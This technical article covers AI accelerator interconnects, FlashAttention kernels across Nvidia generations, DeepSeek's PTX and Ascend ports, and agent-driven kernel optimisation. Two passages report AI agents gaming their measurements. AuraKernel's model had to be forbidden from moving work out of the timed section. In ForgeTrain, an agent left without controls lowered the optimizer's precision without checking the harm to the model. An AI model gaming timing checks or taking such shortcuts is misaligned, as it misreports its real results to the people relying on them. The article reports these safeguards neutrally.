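Early systems with many linked chips ran far below the theoretical limit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 on its 384-chip system, in which each user got only about 20 tokens per second.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (May 2026) is the best test of the links themselves, because it compares chips of the same generation in a 72-chip rack and in ordinary eight-chip servers. Those servers connect to each other over a network at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The table shows total tokens per second per chip, counting prompt tokens, at different per-user speeds.

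| Tokens per second for each user | 72-chip rack | 8-chip servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The rack is far ahead of the ordinary servers only in the middle of the range, where it spread its experts over 32 chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to communication over the servers' slow network, which takes too long to overlap fully with computation. But in every server configuration it lists, the experts were split over at most eight chips, so their traffic could stay on NVLink. The slow network seems to have hurt the servers by making wider splits unattractive.

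A wider split helps because each chip holds fewer experts, so it has fewer weights to read for each token and more memory left for users' data. When Li and colleagues went from 8 to 64 chips in a GB200 rack, with 128 tokens per chip, the time for one expert layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. However, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FastAFD*, tested three other MoE models on such a rack and found that per-chip throughput peaked at 16 or 32 chips, where it was 22 to 114 percent higher than with four.

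SemiAnalysis used recorded coding-agent sessions to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on Nvidia's racks, and measured speeds of 53 to 285 tokens per second per user. A GB200 system handled about 330 simultaneous sessions at 111 tokens per second per user, but only about 5 at 227 tokens per second.

The H200, the best Nvidia chip that the US allows into China, can also be fast for a few users. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek-R1 running at 130 tokens per second per user on H200s with about 4 requests at once. A rack of B300-generation chips handled about 222 requests at once at that speed and produced 5.6 times as many tokens per chip. The rack's chips are newer, so the links between them account for only part of the difference.

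### When computation can hide communication

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding the exchange completely. Suppose each token is a vector of h numbers and each expert has an inner width of d. An expert has three h × d weight matrices, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so an expert does 6hd operations per token. The exchange moves h bytes out in FP8 and 2h bytes back in BF16.

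If a chip does C operations per second and its link moves B bytes per second, the computation takes 6hd/C seconds and the exchange takes 3h/B. The exchange is hidden if it takes no longer than the computation:

3h/B ≤ 6hd/C, or C/B ≤ 2d

The size of the vector cancels out, so only the width of the experts, d, matters. In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so a chip may do at most 6,144 operations for each byte its link can move. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

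The table applies this to four chips at their FP8 peaks. It uses one-way bandwidth because each chip sends 3h bytes for every 3h it receives, since it both sends out its own tokens and returns results for other chips' tokens.

| Chip | FP8 peak (trillion/s) | NVLink, one way (GB/s) | C/B over NVLink | C/B over a 50 GB/s network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,979 | 200 | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 450 | 4,400 | 39,600 |
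| H20 | 296 | 450 | 660 | 5,900 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 | 90,000 |

Over NVLink, the H100 and B200 meet the condition and the H800 does not. The H20 meets it almost ten times over, because its export-compliant design combines slow arithmetic with full-speed links. The H20 would still narrowly pass over a network with 50 gigabytes per second per chip. But *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) uses a 16-chip H20 cluster with only about 12.5 gigabytes per second per chip, which gives a ratio of about 23,700, too high to meet the condition.

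The H800's failure matters less in practice, since no real program runs at the peak rate. Its NVLink, at 200 gigabytes per second, can hide communication as long as the chip performs no more than 1,230 trillion operations per second, or 62 percent of the peak. Communication is also easier to hide in training than in generating text. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and if it sends the same amount of data, as in V3, the limit for a full training step rises to 3d, or 9,216, which the H800 misses by only 7 percent. InfiniBand is a much bigger obstacle. In the forward pass, it can hide communication only up to about 307 trillion operations per second, or 16 percent of the peak, unless the developer cuts the traffic, as DeepSeek did in V3.

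Faster arithmetic makes the condition harder to meet. If a B200 did all its expert multiplications in FP4, C/B would be 10,000. Sending tokens out in FP4 as well would raise the limit only to 2.4d, or about 7,400, so the B200 would fail the condition much as the H800 does in FP8. DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for a balance between arithmetic and bandwidth, because bandwidth beyond the threshold brings little benefit.

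#### Working in waves

Meeting the condition makes it possible to hide the exchange, but the software still has to overlap it with computation. This is awkward within a single layer because an expert can't start before its tokens arrive. DeepSeek-V4's software therefore divides the experts on each chip into small groups, or waves. The chip starts computing each wave as soon as that wave's tokens arrive, while it receives the tokens for the next wave and sends out the results of the previous one.

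Suppose dispatch takes 1 unit of time, computation takes 4 and combine takes 2. Run one after the other, they take 7 units. With four waves, the chip waits 0.25 units for the first tokens, computes for 4 and needs another 0.5 to return the last results. The total is 4.75 units, so the work runs 1.47 times as fast. More waves would bring the total closer to 4.

DeepSeek wrote software that overlaps communication with computation on Nvidia and Huawei chips. It measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times when running models for ordinary use, compared with software that does the steps separately, and up to 1.96 times for small batches that need quick answers. Overlapping alone can at most double the speed, and only when communication and computation take equally long. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version as MegaMoE, a single kernel that does the whole expert layer. Keeping arithmetic, memory and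 links busy at once may push the chip to its power limit and slow it down.

Li and colleagues tested MegaMoE independently on eight B300s. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as running the steps separately at 1,024 or more tokens per chip, which fits DeepSeek's figures. At 16 to 256 tokens per chip, it was only 1.25 to 1.35 times as fast. At up to 128 tokens per chip, Nvidia's own software was at least as fast as MegaMoE because it cut the fixed delays, even though it didn't overlap the steps.

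Better software can still make models run faster on the H20 too. *GC-MoE* (2026), which overlaps dispatch with the experts' multiplications in a different way, was on average 1.19 times as fast as MegaMoE on eight H20s. It was only 3 percent faster at 256 tokens per chip, where reading the weights from memory took most of the time.

### What scheduling cannot recover

Hiding communication keeps a chip busy but doesn't deliver any one token sooner. Each token still has to pass through every layer in order, and in each layer it has to travel to its experts and back while the chip works on other users' tokens. Alternating between two batches can even make each user wait longer, which is why DeepSeek's formula has a factor of two. According to Fu and colleagues, systems that put attention and experts on separate chips need three or more batches when the links are slow, which makes each multiplication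 smaller and less efficient.

Serving a single user on a whole server is a partial exception. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, software that compiles an entire model into one continuously running program, which avoids the delays between kernels. In August 2026, TileRT ran a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai at 340 tokens per second on one server with eight B200s. The best result with conventional software on a 72-chip rack was 181 tokens per second.

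Fast links to other servers did not help at that point. Zhao and colleagues measured delays of 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.3 over NVLink for 64-byte messages, so the two differ little until there is more data to send. But TileRT handles only one request at a time. A developer with slow links still cannot serve many users at once at high speed, which is where the 72-chip rack had its fourfold lead.

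Scheduling also fails if a model needs too much communication relative to its arithmetic. If a developer made V4-Pro's experts half as wide and sent each token to twice as many, the arithmetic would stay the same, but the traffic would double and the limit would fall to 3,072 operations per byte. At peak speed over NVLink, the H100 and B200 would then exceed the limit, while the H20 would stay well below it. An H800's links would hold it to about 31 percent of its FP8 peak.

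The developer then has to change the model, either by using wider experts or by sending fewer bytes. V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, which gives a limit of 4,096. Even the H100 slightly misses that limit at its peak. DeepSeek made the experts 50% wider in V4-Pro.

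## Kernels written for one chip generation

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a chip. Two kernels that do the same arithmetic on the same chip can differ several times in speed. A fast kernel keeps data in the small memories on the chip and the chip's different units busy at the same time. How to do that depends on the chip's design, so a new generation often needs new kernels. Attention is the best-documented example, because developers have written four versions of one attention kernel, FlashAttention, for three generations of Nvidia chips.

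### Keeping the scores out of main memory

Attention uses the scores from comparing queries with keys to average a third set of vectors, the tokens' values. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, then, leaving out a constant factor,

S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. For N tokens, the score matrix S and the weight matrix P each have N × N entries, while the inputs and the output each have only N × d, where d is usually 128.

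A simple implementation uses a separate kernel for each line. It writes S to main memory and reads it back, then does the same with P. With 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, each of the four transfers moves 134 megabytes, and a model repeats the calculation for dozens of attention "heads" in every layer. An A100 needs 0.27 milliseconds per head for the transfers but only 0.11 for the multiplications. On an H100 the times are 0.16 and 0.035 milliseconds, so its tensor cores would be idle about four-fifths of the time.

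Each of a GPU's processor blocks also has a small on-chip memory. On an A100, these memories total about 20 megabytes, and *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) gives their combined bandwidth as around 19 terabytes per second, roughly ten times that of main memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) uses them to compute attention in tiles. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes their share of the output and moves on to the next pair, so it never writes S or P to main memory.

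The difficulty is that softmax needs the sum of a whole row, while the kernel sees only one tile at a time. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the output before division (o). When a tile with new scores s and values v arrives, it updates them:

m′ = max(m, largest new score)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m′)

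o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + sum of e^(s − m′) × v

At the end, the kernel divides o by ℓ to get the output. The 2022 version divided by ℓ after every tile, which gives the same result. This example uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers simple. The first tile has scores 1 and 2 and values 10 and 20, which gives m = 2, ℓ = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and o = 5 + 20 = 25. The second tile has a score of 4 and a value of 40. The maximum rises by 2, so the kernel multiplies the old totals by 1/4 before adding the new tile, which gives ℓ = 0.375 + 1 = 1.375 and o = 6.25 + 40 = 46.25. The output is 33.6, the same as if the kernel had processed all three scores at once.

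Training also needs P in the backward pass, and FlashAttention recomputes it instead of storing it. This adds arithmetic, but in a test with a version of GPT-2, traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory, so the best tile size differs from chip to chip. If a tile doesn't fit in on-chip memory, the kernel cannot run.

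### Versions 2 and 3

The table gives each version's best reported speed with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second.

| Version | Chip | Speed | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | about 95 to 155 | 30–50% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 | does not run | – |
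| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

Version 2 is faster than the first version mainly because it divides the work better. Dao split long texts among the processor blocks, many of which had been idle when there were only a few long texts to process. Within each block, every group of threads now handles its own queries, so the groups no longer exchange partial results through on-chip memory. Version 2 also does less work outside the tensor cores. An A100 does 312 trillion matrix operations per second but only 19.5 trillion ordinary ones, so each ordinary operation takes as long as 16 matrix operations. To avoid some ordinary operations, Dao postponed the division by ℓ until the end. When Dao trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens, each A100 did 225 trillion operations per second, compared with 80 trillion without FlashAttention. With texts of 2,048 tokens,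 where attention is a smaller part of the work, the rate rose only from 149 trillion to 205 trillion.

Version 2 needs no special circuits, so the same code also runs on an H100, but not well. The H100's peak is 3.2 times the A100's, and version 2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it. (The H100 figure covers the forward and backward passes together, which lowers it somewhat.)

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) recovered the rest by using three Hopper features. A separate copying unit moves tiles into on-chip memory while the chip's threads do other work. The tensor cores run asynchronously, so a group of threads can start a multiplication and do something else until it finishes. The tensor cores also support FP8.

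Asynchrony is valuable because a separate, slower unit computes the exponentials in softmax. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. Attention with d = 128 needs 512 matrix operations per exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. In version 3, two groups of threads alternate, so one computes exponentials while the tensor cores multiply for the other. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. Version 3 also starts computing the next tile's scores before finishing the current tile. In a separate test, the full kernel reached 661 trillion operations per second, compared with 582 trillion without this early start and 570 trillion without dedicated threads for copying.

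With FP8, version 3 reached nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second, 1.6 times its 16-bit speed. The gain was less than double partly because FP8 does not speed up the exponentials. Hopper's FP8 instruction also accepts matrices in only one memory layout, so the kernel has to rearrange V on the chip. FP8 is also less accurate. On test data with artificial outliers, its typical error was almost 50 times that of the 16-bit version, though 2.6 times smaller than that of a simpler FP8 method.

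An A100 has no FP8 circuits and gets none of this speedup. The loss is probably small for training, since DeepSeek kept attention in higher precision when it trained V3. On the A100, Dao measured FlashAttention at 3 to 10 times the speed of a standard implementation, so *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, is too pessimistic about that chip when it describes the gains on older hardware as modest. Shah and colleagues measured 3 to 16 times on the H100. FlashAttention runs slower on an A100 than on newer chips but reaches about the same share of the chip's peak speed. The H800, H20 and H200 share the H100's design, so version 3 runs on all of them.

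### Version 4 and the exponential bottleneck

Each processor block in a B200 does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as in an H100, but its exponential unit still does 16. The table shows how many cycles each part takes for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128. The B200 figures come from *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, and the others come from applying the same formulas to the other chips' rates.

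| Chip | Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B300 | about 1,024 | 512 |

On a B200 the two parts take equally long, so even a perfect overlap leaves no slack. Version 4 therefore computes some of the exponentials another way. It works with powers of 2 and splits each exponent into a whole number n and a fraction f, so that 2ˣ = 2ⁿ × 2ᶠ. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes a number's exponent bits. For the fraction, version 4 uses a polynomial:

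2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For x = 3.5, this gives 8 × 1.41409 = 11.3127, and the true value is 11.3137. The largest error is about 0.009 percent, far below the 0.4 percent that rounding to BF16 can add afterwards.

According to the original paper, the polynomial runs on the FMA units, which do ordinary multiply-and-add steps outside the tensor cores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns it to the tensor cores, which makes less sense because they are already fully occupied. The polynomial uses up registers, the small private storage of each thread, so version 4 applies it to only 10 to 25 percent of the entries. That reduces the exponential unit's work from 1,024 cycles to between 768 and 922.

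Version 4 also rescales the running totals only when the maximum score, measured as an exponent of 2, rises by more than 8. In the example above, it rose by 2, so version 4 would have kept m = 2, added 4 to ℓ and 160 to o, and obtained 185 / 5.5, which is again 33.6.

In the backward pass, the bottleneck is on-chip memory access, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. Version 4 reduces this bottleneck with two Blackwell features. One is tensor memory, an extra 256-kilobyte store in each processor block for the tensor cores' results. The other is a mode in which two groups of threads share a multiplication and each loads only half of one input.

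Hopper's matrix instructions do not work on Blackwell, so FlashAttention-3 does not run on a B200. Zadouri and colleagues found FlashAttention-4 up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a simpler language for writing GPU code, and up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's library. The developers write in a web article that newer releases of cuDNN have adopted many of the same techniques and are about as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further average speedup of 7.3 percent on a B200, although one common case became slightly slower.

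A kernel written for one Blackwell chip may not suit another. According to *MpFA* (2026), consumer Blackwell chips such as the RTX 5090 use different matrix instructions from the data-center chips, and kernels written for the consumer chips cannot fully exploit a B200. The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered are probably closer to the consumer design, so version 4's methods would not carry over to them directly.

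Some of the newer work also helps older chips. Version 4 starts the longest pieces of work first, so that no processor block is still busy with a long one after the others have finished. This ordering needs no Blackwell feature, and the developers also added it to version 3. It raised speed on an H200 by 4 to 14 percent.

### 4-bit attention on the B200 and B300

Zhang, Noto and colleagues (2026), in *Attn-QAT*, built a 4-bit attention kernel on top of version 4. Their fastest variant computes the scores in FP4 and the weighted average of the values in FP8. On a B200, it reached 2,026 trillion operations per second, only 1.31 times the speed of 16-bit version 4, although the chip multiplies FP4 numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. On a B300-generation chip, it reached 2,677 trillion, or 1.74 times.

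The difference comes from how many cycles each step takes. With FP4 for the scores and FP8 for the values, the multiplications take at most 384 cycles per tile instead of 1,024. On a B200 the exponentials still take 1,024, so a kernel that overlapped the two perfectly would gain nothing. The measured gain comes from periods of imperfect overlap, which the faster multiplications shorten. Nvidia doubled the exponential rate in the B300, which cuts the exponentials to 512 cycles and allows a gain of up to 2 times. Smaller steps, such as finding the largest score in each row, account for the rest.

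The faster exponential unit seems to help little without the narrow formats. Dividing the measured speeds by the gains gives a 16-bit speed of about 1,540 on both chips, although the two tests used different numbers of attention heads. The full gain therefore requires one particular chip model in the Blackwell generation. The US export score does not reflect this because it counts multiplications, not exponentials.

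Zhang and colleagues also tried FP4 for both multiplications. On a B200 this was slower than 16-bit attention for long texts, taking 27.1 milliseconds instead of 22.6 in a test with 32,768 tokens. The kernel produces P during the calculation, so it has to find scale factors and round P along the way, which adds work for the threads already computing softmax.

*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) gets around that problem by replacing most of the exponentials with a straight line cut off at zero, max(0, Ax + B), and rounding the result. The kernel does not need an accurate exponential because FP4 has only eight non-negative values, and it only has to pick the right one. This all-4-bit kernel ran up to 2.13 times as fast as 16-bit attention on a GB200. The GB200 computes exponentials at the same rate as the B200, so the low ceiling on the B200 was partly due to the algorithm.

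The figure of 2.13 applies to favorable sizes and to attention in which every token attends to every other. Video generators use that kind, but in most language models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The figure also doesn't apply to training, where every run Hu tried with P and V in 4 bits diverged. With P and V in FP8, a complete training step for an 8-billion-parameter model was up to 1.14 times as fast on one chip.

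Four-bit attention also reduces quality somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8 to 75.8 percent. Further training with simulated 4-bit attention raised the score to 77.7 percent. Those tests used FP4 for both multiplications, so the faster kernel, which keeps P and V in FP8, should reduce quality less.

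### DeepSeek's PTX code

Most kernels for Nvidia chips are written in CUDA C++, the main language of Nvidia's CUDA platform. Nvidia's compiler translates this code into PTX, a lower-level language, and Nvidia's assembler turns the PTX into machine code for a particular chip. Developers can also insert PTX instructions into their CUDA code when they want precise control over an operation.

DeepSeek did this in V3's communication kernels. Its V3 technical report describes customizing PTX instructions and automatically tuning the size of the chunks that the kernels send, so that the kernels use less of the L2 cache, which all the processor blocks share, and interfere less with the blocks that are computing. A chip that forwards a token to another chip has no further use for it, so keeping it in the cache would only push out data that the computing blocks need. DeepSeek did not publish how much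 time this saved.

According to DeepSeek's documentation, its DeepEP communication code reads from the chip's main memory using an instruction, `ld.global.nc.L1::no_allocate.L2::256B`, in a way that is not guaranteed to work. The "nc" part marks the data as read-only, which makes the read faster but assumes that the data doesn't change while the kernel runs. In DeepEP, other chips write to that memory during the kernel. Nvidia's rules leave the result undefined when this happens, because the chip could return an outdated copy from a cache.

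DeepSeek first tried ordinary read-only loads, which were fast but could return wrong data. It then noticed that on Hopper the read-only cache is the same as the L1 cache, the one closest to the arithmetic units. The "no_allocate" part of the instruction keeps the data out of that cache, so the cache should hold no outdated copy. The instruction gave correct results in DeepSeek's tests on Hopper chips, and DeepSeek provided a setting that turns it off for chips where it fails.

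DeepSeek wrote some instructions in PTX, one level below CUDA C++. Only in that sense had it "bypassed CUDA", as news reports said in January 2025. It still depended on Nvidia's software, although some readers concluded otherwise. PTX is part of the CUDA platform, and Nvidia defines it and supplies the tools that compile it. The rest of DeepEP's kernel code is CUDA C++, and the first release also relied on NVSHMEM, Nvidia's library for communication between chips.

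Using PTX is not unusual either. FlashAttention-4 is written in a Python-based language that the CUDA toolkit compiles through PTX, and the language also lets developers add their own PTX. Zhang and colleagues used PTX instructions to convert numbers to FP4.

Handwritten PTX ties a developer more closely to Nvidia than ordinary CUDA code does, since anyone moving the kernel to an AMD or Huawei chip has to find a replacement for each instruction. It can even tie the code to one chip generation. Nvidia's assembler can translate ordinary PTX for later Nvidia chips, but the matrix instructions in FlashAttention-3 work only on Hopper. DeepSeek also vouched for its undocumented load instruction only on Hopper.

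## Moving kernels to other chips

A developer who wants FlashAttention's or DeepEP's speed on another maker's chip can reuse the mathematics but has to write most of the kernel again. Without proper kernels, a model can run far more slowly. AMD's hundredfold speedup of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X came almost entirely from replacing generic code. Writing kernels requires programmers who know the chip well. This work may be getting easier because some kernel languages leave many details of the chip to a compiler, and because AI agents can write and test kernels.

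### Why a port is a redesign

A programmer writes code for one thread on an Nvidia chip, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it in groups of 32. All the copies in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time. When one group is waiting for memory, the processor block running it automatically switches to another group, which hides much of the delay.

Huawei's Ascend chips have fewer, larger cores. Cube cores handle matrices, and vector cores apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The program has to move each block of data through several small on-chip memories itself, starting each copy early enough to keep the core from running out of work. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training DeepSeek-V4 on the Ascend 910C, explains that one part of an Ascend kernel runs on the server's ordinary processor, where it chooses tile sizes and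 divides the work among the cores, while the other part runs on the chip. Changing one part often requires changing the other.

Attention, for example, is split between two kinds of core on an Ascend 910. The cube cores compute the scores, the vector cores turn them into weights, and the cube cores multiply the weights by the values. The scores have to pass through main memory to get from the cube cores to the vector cores, a transfer that FlashAttention avoids on Nvidia's chips.

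Computing attention for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each vector, takes roughly 8.4 million operations and moves about 197 kilobytes between the cores, if scores have 32 bits and weights have 16. If that traffic went through the 910C's main memory, at 3.2 terabytes per second, it would limit attention to about 137 trillion operations per second, or 17 percent of the chip's peak. A good Ascend kernel therefore needs tile sizes and an order of work that keep this traffic in the chip's cache.

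Kernels may need retuning even within one Ascend model. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950PR, the 950 with cheaper memory, with different core counts and cache sizes. They attribute this partly to Huawei selling chips with defects as lower grades. The one they tested had 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. In a test of memory delays, 56 pieces of work took 182 nanoseconds and 64 took 391, apparently because the last eight had to wait for a second round. A kernel that splits its work into 64 equal pieces would leave this chip's vector cores idle more than 40 percent of the time.

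Huawei is also trying to make it easier to port kernels to its chips. Its Ascend 950PR supports a programming style similar to Nvidia's, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two unnamed people who said DeepSeek is helping to shape the design of later Huawei chips.

### TileLang

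TileLang is an open-source language in which a programmer describes a kernel as operations on tiles. A matrix multiplication takes four steps:

1. Reserve on-chip space for one tile of each input and for a running total.
2. Copy the next tile of each input into that space.
3. Multiply the two tiles, add the product to the total, and go back to step 2 until the inputs run out.
4. Copy the total to main memory.

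The programmer chooses the tile sizes. The compiler decides which thread handles which numbers, how to arrange each tile in on-chip memory, which matrix instruction to use and where one part of the program must wait for another. None of the four steps refers to threads or cube cores, so the same description could in principle work on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, though the best tile sizes will usually differ between them. A programmer who wants the highest speed can still control some details by hand.

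DeepSeek used TileLang heavily for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's design would otherwise have required hundreds of small operations, and kernels written in TileLang replaced most of them. DeepSeek also improved the compiler in two ways:

- Each time a program starts a kernel, the ordinary processor first checks that the data has the right type and shape. TileLang now generates compiled code for these checks, which cut their cost from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. The saving matters most for small kernels, which may themselves run for only a few microseconds.
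- The compiler uses Z3, a program that proves statements about numbers, to find safe shortcuts. For example, it can replace four small reads with one large read if it can prove that the four addresses are always next to each other. If it can prove that two threads never touch the same location, neither has to wait for the other. The proofs add a few seconds to compilation.

DeepSeek can also make a TileLang kernel match the output of a handwritten CUDA kernel bit for bit, which makes errors easier to find. It calls the speed of its TileLang kernels competitive but gives no figures. DeepSeek wrote its expert-layer kernel, MegaMoE, in CUDA rather than TileLang, so moving it to Ascend required a separate version.

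### DeepSeek's libraries for Ascend

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of TileLang and five libraries:

- DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication
- DeepEP, for sending tokens between chips
- FlashMLA, for sparse attention
- TileKernels, for vector operations and moving data
- DeepSelect, for selecting data

DeepSeek had already published a counterpart to each one for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend version of TileLang translates programs into Ascend C, Huawei's own kernel language. According to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that the libraries came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests. The two companies also worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

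This shows that the whole set can be ported, but gives little indication of how much labor the port took. DeepSeek had help from Huawei's engineers and gave no labor figures. Having a fast Ascend version of every kernel also doesn't mean that the same TileLang code runs on both Ascend and Nvidia chips. A kernel that runs close to the Ascend 950's limit can still be much slower than the same kernel on an Nvidia H100, because the 950's peak FP8 throughput is about half the H100's. The release included no comparison with Nvidia's chips, as 송 (2026) pointed out in *딥시크, 화웨이 어센드용 오픈소스 도구로 쿠다 장벽 겨냥…엔비디아 성능 비교는 빠졌다*.

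Shan and Patel interpret the release as part of a trade. Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to demonstrate them, and DeepSeek has leading models but can't buy the computing it needs. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a commentary on V4, is more cautious, arguing that running V4 on Ascend doesn't show that CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, has caught up, or that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models.

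The two views are easier to reconcile if the difficulty of porting depends on who does it. DeepSeek has some of the best kernel programmers in the world, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary company could have done the same. But other companies can now use the results. On December 1, DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its own users, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A company that runs DeepSeek's models can use this code unchanged, but a company that designs a new kind of attention will still need new kernels.

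### AuraKernel

AI agents could help with those. AuraKernel, which the Shenzhen team built for the 910C, starts with a correct kernel and searches for a faster version.

It first chooses tile sizes. A tile of results with m rows and n columns gets mn/(m + n) operations out of each byte of 16-bit input it loads. That is 64 for a 128 × 128 tile and 128 for a 256 × 256 one, but the running totals of the larger tile take up 256 kilobytes instead of 64. Loading, multiplying and writing back overlap, so the slowest of them sets the pace:

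time = max(loading, multiplying, writing back, control logic)

The team measured how long each stage takes on the chip, and a solver picks the tile sizes that fit in the on-chip memories and have the lowest predicted time. This step alone cut the running time of ordinary matrix multiplication by 6.55 percent.

A language model then improves the code in a loop:

1. It proposes a change, based on which part of the chip is holding the kernel back.
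2. The system compiles the new version and checks its results with a test that the model can't edit.
3. If the results are correct, the system times the kernel on a real chip and records how busy each unit was.
4. It keeps the new version if it is at least 2 percent faster. After repeated failures, it returns to an earlier version and tries another direction.
5. It stores successful changes, with the measurements before and after, for use on later kernels.

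The team also forbade the model from moving work out of the timed part of the program, which would make a kernel look faster without saving any time overall.

The table gives results for kernels used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attention and indexer kernels have two figures because the team tested each in two settings.

| Kernel | Starting code | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, forward | Ascend C | 1.09 and 1.23 |
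| Sparse attention, backward | Ascend C | 1.21 and 1.24 |
| Indexer, backward | Ascend C | 1.16 and 1.21 |
| Normalization, forward | generic Triton | 11.90 |
| Normalization, backward | generic Triton | 3.42 |

The largest speedup reflects the slowness of the starting code more than the agent's skill. The forward normalization kernel needs to read and write a total of about 1.1 gigabytes. One of the 910C's two dies, which software treats as separate devices, could do that in about 0.7 milliseconds. The Triton version took 20.9 milliseconds, about 30 times as long, and AuraKernel's version took 1.76 milliseconds.

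The attention kernels were a harder test because Ascend versions already existed. Even so, that baseline was far from the chip's limits. In the backward kernel, no profiled unit was busy for much more than a third of the time, and a speedup of 1.24 leaves most of the spare capacity unused. The backward attention and indexer kernels took up 22 percent of the chips' computing time, so making them about 1.2 times as fast saves about 4 percent of that time. This work was part of a larger effort that raised the whole system's utilization from 11.67 to 34.22 percent.

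### ForgeTrain

*ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write entire training frameworks, the software that runs a training job across many chips. General frameworks have to support many models and chips, which adds overhead and rules out some optimizations. ForgeTrain's agents write a new framework for each combination of model and chip.

The agent must first reproduce an existing framework so that every intermediate result the system checks matches bit for bit. In one case this first version ran at about 80 percent of the original's speed. The agent may then change the order of calculations, merge kernels and overlap communication, as long as the model learns equally well. It can't edit the tests. When the team removed all these controls, the agent made one framework faster by reducing the optimizer's precision from 32 to 16 bits, without checking whether this harmed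 the model.

The table shows five of the seven results. The other two, for small models on H100s, were gains of 4.9 and 9.1 percent.

| Model | Chip | Existing framework | Its MFU (%) | ForgeTrain's MFU (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5 1B | H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.5 | 50.8 | 4.7 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.7 | 51.2 | 5.2 |
| MiniCPM5 16B, an MoE model | H100 | Megatron-LM | 23.5 | 27.6 | 17.7 |
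| MiniCPM5 1B | Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 40.2 | 46.4 | 15.5 |
| MiniCPM5 130M | Ascend 910 | PyTorch | 23.0 | 30.6 | 33.2 |

Megatron-LM is a strong baseline, although Nvidia built it for much larger models and clusters than these. MindSpeed is Huawei's counterpart. Ordinary PyTorch is a weak baseline, which probably explains much of the largest gain.

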